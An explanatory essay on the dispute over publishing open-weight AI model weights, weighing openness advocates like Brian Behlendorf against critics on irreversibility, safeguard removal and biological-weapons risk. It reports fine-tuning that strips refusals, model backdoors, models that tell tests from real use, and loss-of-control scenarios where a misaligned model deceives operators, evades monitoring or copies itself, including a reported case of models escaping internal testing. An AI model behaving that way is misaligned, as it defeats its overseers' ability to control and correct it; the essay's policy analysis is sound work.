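# Critics of Open-Weight AI Release and Their Dispute with Brian Behlendorf and Other Openness Advocates

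## What Behlendorf and the openness advocates argue

A trained AI model depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let outsiders use the models only through a service, where the developers can monitor users and cut off their access.

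Critics and openness advocates disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Critics say that publication permanently spreads the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also say it makes loss of control more likely, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop it. Openness advocates answer that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that closed control concentrates power in a few companies. These advocates include Brian Behlendorf, a veteran of open-source software who became chief AI strategist at the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other shared software projects.

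People often call open-weight models "open source", but open source AI has to meet a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, wants users to have the freedom to use, study, modify and share an AI system. To give users that freedom, developers must release the code and information about the training data as well as the weights.

Weights alone are enough for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves. Fine-tuning lets a hospital adapt a model to its own paperwork, but it also lets someone remove the model's refusals. A closed developer's other safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, depend on the model running on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to downloaded weights.

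### Behlendorf's record

Behlendorf co-founded the Apache Software Foundation, which organizes volunteer projects around the basic technologies of the internet, and was its first president. Constellation Research's undated profile *Brian Behlendorf* also lists seats on the boards of the Mozilla Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, helped produce the main joint texts on AI that carry his name. By May 2022 he was running the Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that works to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source code, and he testified about that work at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

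Behlendorf's record on AI is thin. He signed a statement in 2023, co-wrote a paper in 2024 and attended two workshops. In a podcast, Chartable's *The Evolution of AI From Information Challenges to Overload With Brian Behlendorf*, he discussed how to establish identity and build trust in AI models, but he has said little in public about whether a company should publish frontier weights, the weights of the most capable models of the day. His testimony to Congress is detailed, but it concerns software. Any account of his position on frontier weights is therefore partly guesswork, based on the statement, which he signed with 1,820 others, and the paper, which he wrote with 15 co-authors.

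### The statement of October 2023

The larger of those texts, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, dates from the eve of the British government's AI Safety Summit and has 1,821 signatures. Camille François of Columbia University drafted it with Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir, then both at Mozilla, according to *Openness as Antidote* (2026), a later account from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics. Behlendorf's name is 22nd on the list, which also includes Yann LeCun of Meta, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

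The signatories first concede that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", since malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They say this has happened "time and time again" but give no examples, though they presumably have open-source software in mind.

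The openness advocates also chose a position that is easy to attack. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that tight proprietary control is the *only* path to protection from society-scale harm. A person can reject that belief and still think that one particular model should stay closed.

The warning about power is a single sentence: hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power "in ways that hurt competition and innovation". A fuller version came out the following month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai. The essay argues that if a law stops developers from publishing strong models, rich organizations can still train their own and ruthless ones can get existing models through blackmail, bribery or theft, while everybody else goes without. The groups with the models could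 become more powerful than any state, and large gaps in power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies.

This is a serious argument against letting a handful of firms permanently hold the strongest technology. But it fits poorly with the case for unrestricted release, because if a model can make its owner stronger than a state, that is also a very good reason to care about who downloads it.

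Toward the end, the signatories say they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". So a person could sign in good conscience while believing the next frontier model should not be released at all. Behlendorf's signature commits him to valuing openness in general, but to very little about any particular release.

### The Columbia framework

Four months later, on February 29, 2024, Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 40 people from this divided camp, including Behlendorf, to try to get them to agree at least on terms. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) describes the divisions. Some favor staged release, which means giving access first to selected users and publishing the weights later or not at all. Others care more about openness in other parts of an AI system, and still others want every part to be as open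 as possible.

The meeting led to a paper in May, with Behlendorf as one of its 16 authors. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that openness in AI comes in many forms and degrees. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, consist of datasets, code and weights, each with several parts. The weights, for instance, include the base model, snapshots saved during training, compressed copies and versions adapted to particular tasks. A developer can publish any of these parts under a permissive or restrictive license, with thorough documentation or hardly any.

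Two models from their survey show how much "open" models can differ. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but the Open Source Initiative objected that the license was not open source. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models in early 2024 with the full training data, the training and evaluation code, the logs and more than 500 snapshots from training. An outside researcher could search that data for the source of an OLMo model's odd behavior. With Llama 2, the researcher would have little more than the finished weights to work from.

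Openness advocates argue that safety depends on the whole system as well as the model. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model can add a content filter and log usage. The model alone often lacks the context to tell legitimate use from misuse, since a polite email asking for payment details might be an ordinary invoice or a fraud. Judging only the model would miss both the protections and the dangers that come from where and how people run it.

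That is sensible, but it also supports the critics. If much of a product's safety comes from the filters and logs around the model, a person who downloads only the weights gets the capability without them and decides alone what to add back. In an appendix of debated topics, Basdevant and colleagues ask how to deal with "risks created by the ability to remove guardrails" once weights are widely available, but they give no answer.

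The appendix also contains the critics' main question, almost word for word: "Should the most advanced FMs be open sourced?" Below it, the paper reports the view of scholars who find the trade-off unacceptable because malicious users could disable safeguards and fine-tune new dangerous capabilities into a model. The paper, which bears Behlendorf's name, neither endorses nor rebuts this view, and it takes no position on whether any model is too dangerous to release. It also leaves open whether developers should release models in stages and whether outsiders should assess a model before it reaches the market.

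It is also more cautious about power than the 2023 statement. It points out that adapting a large model takes expensive chips and that openness does not necessarily end the concentrated influence of well-resourced labs.

A later version, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society. Like the 2024 version, it gives no definitive list of requirements for openness. One co-author explains in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026) that this was deliberate, because the group wanted a common vocabulary for weighing trade-offs case by case. Columbia IGP's announcement credits François and LeCun, along with collaborators from Mozilla, Current AI, the Open Source Initiative, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other institutions. It does not name Behlendorf, so it is safer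 to treat only the 2024 version as representing his views.

### Taking the case to government

Mozilla and its allies said much more when they addressed the US government. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gathered nearly 50 signatories for a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department had asked for public comments on open models. According to Mozilla's (2024) summary, the signatories wanted officials to consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. They cited a six-step method for assessing it, proposed by researchers at Stanford and Princeton. They preferred rules on how people deploy AI to rules on who may share a model, and they did not want national security agencies to settle the policy alone.

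Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology summarized the case for openness by saying that the benefits of open models are "rather clear, while the risks compared to closed models aren't". That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a release. This rule is reasonable where mistakes are easy to undo, and much of the dispute with the critics is about whether a mistaken release can be easily undone.

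Mozilla also alleged that the closed companies' warnings about misuse conceal "a clear agenda to stifle competition". Perhaps some of them do, but a selfish motive would not show that the warnings are false.

The Columbia group met again in San Francisco on November 19, 2024, to discuss safety. Behlendorf attended but was not in the working group that prepared the meeting. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) sets out the resulting research agenda, which covers gaps in existing definitions of harm, safety tools for open models, classifiers that detect harmful content, and ways to involve the communities that AI affects. Another track dealt with AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Participants granted that the usual protections, such as content filters and model tuning, have limits when a system books travel or edits code instead of only producing text. No track addressed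 when a developer should withhold weights.

Individuals signed the 2023 statement, but organizations, most of them companies, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies on August 2. OpenAI had signed late, and Anthropic had published its own reply instead of signing. A later version from August lists about 270 organizations, including Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but does not name Behlendorf. The Linux Foundation explained its support in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which quotes its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, rather than Behlendorf. The letter is evidence of what his organization wants, but it would be a stretch to treat it as his own view.

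Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. Many signatories have a financial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power to people who use them.

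The signatories concede more about risk than their predecessors did in 2023, calling the risks of open weights "real and distinct". They write that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. The Linux Foundation cites Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which turned to an open model during a breach in July 2026 when closed ones would not do the work. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which intruders can breach and which can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect.

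They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The closest they come to saying when a restriction would be timely is to call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Applied strictly, that means waiting until the harm has happened, which fits poorly with their own admission that nobody can recall the weights after release.

### The analogy with open-source software

All these texts draw on the history of open-source software, which Behlendorf has spoken about directly. He told the House committee in 2022 that "you fix a hole once and everybody benefits", no matter where they come from or how much they paid. He cited research by Google's Project Zero, which found that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed security holes in 15 days on average during 2021. He also puzzled one of the congressmen by saying he would sooner trust a package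 in which people had found and quickly fixed many holes than one with no known holes, because a clean record probably means that nobody has looked.

Lauren Knausenberger, then the US Air Force's chief information officer, gave the US House of Representatives a comparison that supports the case for openness. Log4j, an open-source component used all over the internet, turned out in late 2021 to have a severe flaw, which the community found and fixed fairly quickly and in public. SolarWinds was a commercial product with secret code, and attackers planted malicious software in it. She said that in such a case, months could pass before anyone knew there was a problem.

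Advocates can also point to failed attempts at restriction. Mozilla says American export controls on the encryption in early web browsers were counterproductive. In its strongest form, the argument is that secrecy failed to keep software safe because determined attackers found the flaws anyway, while the people who could have helped were kept from seeing them.

Behlendorf qualified his argument heavily in his testimony, but people who apply it to AI tend to leave the qualifications out. Enough eyeballs are said to make all bugs shallow, but he told the committee that many projects, including some that a lot of other software depends on, do not have enough. A study by the company Sonatype had found known vulnerabilities in 29 percent of major open-source projects, counting the other code they need to run. In his written testimony for the Open Source Security Foundation (2022), he added that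 open-source software will never be free of security defects and that most projects, even critical ones, never get a formal expert review. Even when code is public, someone has to pay for such a review, and he put the average cost at $150,000 to $250,000 (in the hearing itself he said $50,000 to $100,000).

Some of this carries over to weights. Outside researchers who have a model's weights can study its internals, try to break its refusals and publish what they learn, which is useful to closed developers too. But a reviewer can trace a fault in source code to a particular line and change it, because people wrote the code and others can read it. That is harder with weights, which are numbers produced by training. Basdevant and colleagues themselves note that the idea of modifying the source code becomes fuzzy for models, and that there seems to be no simple way to remove a piece of information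 from a trained model without retraining it. They also mention projects that aim to let contributors patch a model's weights much as programmers patch code.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who testified alongside Behlendorf, was blunter about the limits of inspection. "There's no good way to know if a downloaded model has a back door", he said, meaning a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger. Such back doors can survive even after a developer adapts the model to a new task. Lohn was speaking in 2022 about tampering, a narrower worry than misuse, but his statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model becomes trustworthy because anyone can inspect it.

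Critics also say that a research paper describes a capability, while released software is the capability. David Siegel of the investment firm Two Sigma, who defends open models in Fortune (2026), grants that "that asymmetry is real". He answers that much the same is true of science, where nobody knows what a published result might enable, yet governments do not classify physics. Governments do classify some physics, however, especially the design of nuclear weapons. The comparison therefore supports openness as a general rule, with exceptions for the most dangerous material, a position many critics would accept.

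The analogy with software is weakest in what happens after somebody finds a flaw. Old versions of software also stay in use, and organizations were still patching Log4j half a year after the discovery. But the Log4j flaw endangered the people running it, so they had good reason to install the fix. When a model's flaw is that it will help plan an attack, the person planning the attack has no wish to fix it and will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

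## The critics' case that release cannot be undone

Critics argue that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can undo the release, even if the model later proves dangerous. Anyone can copy the weights without limit, and anyone with moderate skill can train away the model's refusals. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, force them to adopt a fix or withdraw it.

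Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this argument early and in full in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, about a month before Mozilla's joint statement. Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute then in Oxford. They thought openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and most AI, and they did not call any model of 2023 too dangerous to publish. But they expected that some models soon might be, and wanted developers to hold those back, "at least initially".

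The argument depends on some dangers coming to light only after release. Seger and colleagues say this happens often, sometimes many months later, when someone finds a new way to prompt a model or connects it to other software. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that testing before release has since become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They work at the safety group Concordia AI and at Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, so they are not opponents of openness.

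The harm also has to be serious. Nobody can recall Llama 2 either, and few people worry about that.

### Copying

Weights are files small enough to pass around. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week someone had leaked them online.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

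Seger herself later said that people overstate the point. In a 2024 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, she said that if Hugging Face and GitHub take a model down, most people will struggle to find it, although someone who knows where to look will still get a copy. Removing a model from the main platforms could therefore stop most casual users from making fake nude images with it. It would do very little to stop one determined group planning a massacre, which is the case the critics care about most.

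Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database, disagreed with the critics in July 2026, writing on his blog, antirez, that "the real risk is leaks, not releases". He argued that a closed model is also only a few terabytes of data, which one insider with bad intentions could put online. Open models, by contrast, come out after testing and after similar models have been available through a service for a while.

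He is right that closed weights are not necessarily safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, warns that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, though it reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But with closed weights a leak is only a possibility, whereas publication guarantees that others will have copies. And if leaks are dangerous because nobody can reverse them, releasing an equally capable model is dangerous for the same reason.

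### Safeguards and the power to intervene

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious. Most users would never do that work themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. People have already made thousands of such versions of open-weight text models.

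Closed models have weak safeguards too. Users talk them out of their refusals, and the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell can override safety training. But a closed developer can respond by banning accounts, limiting use, investigating abuse, updating the safeguards or discontinuing the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the last four among the powers a developer loses over a downloaded copy.

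Even honest users may keep a flawed version of a model. Seger and colleagues observe that safety updates often remove something, which gives people who liked the old behavior a reason to skip them.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Raffi Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that critics exaggerate what closed developers achieve by being able to revoke access. He is responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian replies that the power to revoke access comes from a contract, so it applies only to a lab's own customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Many of the strongest open-weight models come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, which are mostly outside Washington's reach. Two million open models are already on Hugging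 Face.

This is a good objection to the idea that American labs can protect the world by keeping their own models closed, but a much weaker one to the premise that release is irreversible. A criminal who wants help from a model that exists only on a company's servers has to become a customer, even if under a false name, and the company then has a chance to notice. The criminal can avoid this only if somebody has published a model good enough for the job. So Krikorian's point depends on earlier releases that nobody can take back. He agrees with the critics that release cannot be undone when he writes that there is "no single kill switch".

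### Loss of control

In all these cases, the danger is that a person misuses a model that follows instructions. Loss of control is a separate worry because it could happen without anyone intending harm. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might deceive its operators, evade their monitoring or copy itself to other machines.

If such a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can shut down every copy, unless the model has already sent its weights elsewhere. If the weights are public, nobody has a list of the copies. Every company, hobbyist and government running one would have to hear the warning, believe it, and give up a system they may depend on. Some would be running an altered version and assume the warning didn't apply to them. Others would have bought a product without knowing which model it used. Shutting down 99 percent of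 the copies would not be enough, because anyone could copy the rest again.

Safety researchers have mostly made this argument in passing. Seger and colleagues listed the ability to spread autonomously among the flaws that could reach many products before anyone fixed them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including any ability to circumvent monitoring, and the original developer cannot guarantee that those developers will adopt a fix. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei named "serious alignment problems" alongside misuse as a reason open-weight models may carry more risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that other people can build a downloaded model into an autonomous agent with access to tools without the developer knowing.

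*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) examines how easily people can push models toward or away from behavior such as avoiding shutdown, and it describes a further difficulty. To prevent loss of control, developers want operators to be able to steer a model toward safety, but malicious users can often use similar techniques to steer an open-weight model the other way. A developer could try to lock the weights against changes, but then well-meaning users might be unable to repair a misaligned copy.

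Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if the evidence changes. That is fair, since the argument that release makes it worse is deduced from how copying works, and nobody has measured the effect. Yet they describe much of the same mechanism under accidents, where they warn that a flaw in a popular open-weight model, such as an ability to game monitoring, can spread through many applications and make them fail together.

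Others accept the danger but expect it to start elsewhere. Sanfilippo thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier lab, while staff are testing a new model. Recent events support this view. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. The blogger danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, makes a similar case in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. danielms fears AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it, but argues that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough for that and cannot work on their own for long enough, and that the smaller labs using them lack the computing power.

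Both replies are probably right that the trouble would begin at the labs, but neither addresses the premise that nobody could recall a misaligned model once its weights were public. Open-weight models have been trailing closed ones by months. Unless that gap widens a lot, as danielms thinks it might, these replies are reasons to worry about the labs first and about open weights a little later.

### Concentrated control

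The reply about power is that the alternative is dangerous too, which is compatible with all the critics' premises. Sanfilippo believes AI could lead to human extinction, but the problem he wants fixed first is that "a few CEOs", whom nobody chose for the task, are making hard choices for humanity. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Stoica also doubts that American restrictions would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

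An episode from June 2026 supports both sides. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all customers worldwide. The critics' point is that no government could do that to published weights. But the episode also gives openness advocates a strong example of the risk of depending on a closed supplier, because one letter from one government led to every customer losing access.

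Seger and colleagues had tried to address this concern in 2023. They credited openness with three benefits (outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI) and asked whether developers could provide each at less risk.

They suggested evaluating models by giving auditors and selected researchers special access, releasing models in stages, and paying members of the public who report safety problems. OpenAI had tried such payments for ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, though few contained anything new to the company.

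They thought openness contributes to progress mainly by helping people find new uses for existing models, and does less to advance the frontier, which takes money and chips that few outsiders have. Some safety research needs full access to a model's internals, and for that they proposed special research services or downloads restricted to vetted recipients.

The critics were most skeptical that publishing weights spreads control over AI. It gives other developers more influence, but it gives the general public little say over how companies build and use AI. It can even strengthen the company that publishes, which can add outsiders' improvements to its own products. The critics preferred government regulation, citizens' assemblies and boards that the public helps to choose.

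Most of these alternatives share a weakness, because somebody has to decide who gets access. Seger and colleagues worried that companies would favor friendly researchers, so they proposed that an independent body grant access. Three years later, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access for research on defensive security, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

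The critics' case for waiting also has a gap. They argue that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, which assumes that waiting keeps the choice open. If a few companies or a government use the time to entrench themselves, that may be very hard to undo as well. Amodei's own greatest fear is of such an irreversible outcome, in which an authoritarian state uses AI to gain permanent military superiority.

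### What the critics ask for

Amodei wrote his July 2026 post after the industry letter in favor of open weights and reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he calls such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He also thinks a ban on business use would miss the people who plan attacks, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

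He also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He asks it to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and can catch up with far less computing power. Finally, he wants safety testing to be required before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

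The measures on chips and distillation mostly respond to his fear of authoritarian states, and he says it is irrelevant to this fear whether those states publish their weights. The measures would affect irreversible releases only indirectly, by slowing some of the developers who make them. Sanfilippo expects China's progress to continue whatever the export policy.

Testing is the demand that bears directly on release. The same test can have very different consequences for open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can pass with its filters and monitoring switched on. Tse and colleagues argue that testers should judge an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced person could turn it into, and should therefore consider it dangerous at a lower level of capability. Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If its developer may not publish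 it, the model is effectively banned, but the ban is based on evidence about the model, not on where it comes from. Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a dispute between Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more open American models.

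Tse and colleagues use their lower thresholds to define three zones. Developers may publish a model in the green zone, even allowing for what others might do to it afterwards. A model in the yellow zone gets a staged or restricted release, and in the red zone the developer suspends the release. Z.ai staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, letting vetted security partners test it before it published the weights. The boundaries can move, because a society with better defenses can tolerate a more capable model. Staged release gives people time to find problems and prepare, but if the developer then publishes the weights, the release is still irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* rules out open weights for the most capable tier of models and keeps them for the two tiers below.

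Governments have fewer options after publication. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but "only at the right chokepoints", and weights that anyone can download are not a chokepoint. Courts could make developers pay for harms they should have foreseen, but Seger and colleagues warn that liability cannot stop a release in advance and is hard to enforce when a criminal used the model to cause the harm. Although Sanfilippo disagrees with Amodei, he also wants common rules. He wants a joint international body to help decide whether a model is safe enough, because he doesn't trust any single company to judge that alone.

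Seger said in 2024 that nearly everyone in the workshops she attended accepted that there might one day be a model nobody should be able to download. They disagreed about when that would happen and which capabilities would justify the restriction. Some openness advocates also allow for such a case. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only if the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures cannot reduce it. Critics could accept that rule when the tests are clear. When the tests are inconclusive, the developer may publish under that rule but should wait according to the argument from irreversibility.

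## Marginal risk and the evidence on biological weapons

Whether a test of a model is conclusive depends partly on what the testers compare the model with. A correct answer from an open-weight model to a difficult question about viruses is less worrying if the answer is also in a library. Marginal risk is the risk of some harm with the release minus the risk without it. The risk without it is rarely zero, because would-be attackers already have search engines, textbooks, closed models and all the earlier open-weight models.

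### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual method for estimating marginal risk. Mozilla and its allies cited the paper to the Commerce Department, and the Columbia framework summarizes it. Many of its 25 authors were academics, but others worked at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which publish or promote open models.

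An analyst using the method first describes the threat, including who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone amateur and a state laboratory need very different help. The analyst then estimates how large the risk is without open models and how well existing defenses work, which in biology include controls on buying certain materials.

The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to that risk. If the comparison is with a closed model, the analyst has to check how well its safeguards work in practice, because users get around those too. The analyst then asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, perhaps with AI, and finally states the assumptions behind the estimate, such as how quickly models will improve.

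In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered all six steps. The researchers concluded that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. But not all their findings favored release. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake nude images, because anyone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, while a closed developer can at least try to block such requests.

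That finding concerned models like Llama 2 and is now out of date. Openness advocates also sometimes rely on the method for more than it can do. Kapoor and colleagues warn that it can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits and leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

The US government reached a similar position in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, though people who cite the report as a verdict for openness tend to omit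 that it left future restrictions possible.

### The baseline keeps moving

An invented example shows the main weakness of the method. Suppose existing tools let 10 of 1,000 would-be attackers succeed, and a developer publishes a model that lets 2 more succeed, which looks minor. The next developer starts from 12 and also adds 2. After ten such releases, 30 attackers succeed, three times as many as at the start, although each release added only 2. The last release even looks safer than the first, because it raises the total by 7 percent, from 28 to 30, while the first raised it by 20 percent, from 10 to 12.

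The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection in general terms, and Tse and colleagues adopt it in their November 2026 framework. Small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large increase, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

But the total doesn't show what withholding one model would achieve. If the tenth developer holds back, 28 people succeed instead of 30, and that developer can't bring the number back to 10. Holding back may achieve even less if two developers have near-identical models ready, since an attacker who can't get one will download the other. Each developer can then truthfully say that its release adds nothing, even though the two together add 2.

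The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A company controls only its own release, so it can reasonably ask what that release adds. A government considering a rule for all ten developers should compare 30 with 10. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because advocates tend to defend single releases while critics worry about the whole series.

Tse and colleagues try to use both comparisons. They recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. This is practical, but the best closed models improve quickly, so a model that would have needed the most intensive testing in 2025 might get lighter checks now. To compensate, they set red lines for unacceptable outcomes and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

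Tse and colleagues' thresholds also depend on where people will run the model and who might misuse it. They leave developers to judge how much each factor matters, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

### Experiments with people

Critics most often cite biology when they argue that a single release could be catastrophic. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described a well-known early experiment in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Hackathon participants posing as attackers put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one fine-tuned to remove its refusals. Meta's version usually refused, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information they wanted. The paper concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models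 would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developer had safeguarded those models.

The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals, but much weaker evidence about marginal risk, because no group of participants worked with the internet alone. Participants might have found the same information with a search engine, only more slowly. Kapoor and colleagues criticize this omission, and add that the study doesn't examine how much help an attacker could get by tricking a closed model. They consider the study insufficient by itself to show an increased risk, though they don't call it wrong.

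Two studies published in January 2024 did include a comparison group that had only the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organization RAND had teams plan attacks, and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave 100 biologists and students related tasks. Neither study found that access to a language model gave a statistically significant advantage. Both tested models that are now very old.

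Newer trials have had more mixed results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without biological training worked on written and computer-based problems with either language models or only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted practical tasks, again with or without language models. About 5 percent of those with models completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A pooled estimate put the uplift at about 1.4 times, with a range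 from modestly worse performance to more than a doubling.

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that good answers from a model don't quickly give people practical laboratory skills. But a trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss the effect that critics fear most, such as if a model raised the number of successful attackers from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. With a weapon that could cause a pandemic, those two extra attackers would matter enormously.

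The trial is also dated, because it tested models from mid-2025 and people can now download better ones. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 has overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025.

### Tests of open-weight models

Most of the evidence about particular open-weight models comes from testing the models themselves, which is cheaper than a trial with people but harder to interpret. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which looks for common danger signs across companies, finds no single biological evaluation that could serve as a standard. Frontier models score around 52 percent on a virology test where experts score around 22 percent. These scores show that the models know a lot of virology, but they don't measure how many more people could carry out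 an attack. The paper rates Anthropic's uplift trials with experts as the most relevant evidence, but notes that nobody has standardized them.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tested what an attacker might do with them. They fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that they trained it on tasks related to biological threats and let it browse the web. Even so, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

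That slight increase is the kind of step the invented example describes. OpenAI had a partial answer, because its "High" threshold doesn't change when other developers release models. But its comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because a slightly weaker model without o3's monitoring and account bans could still be more useful to an attacker. OpenAI also had an interest in a favorable result, although it published its method for others to criticize.

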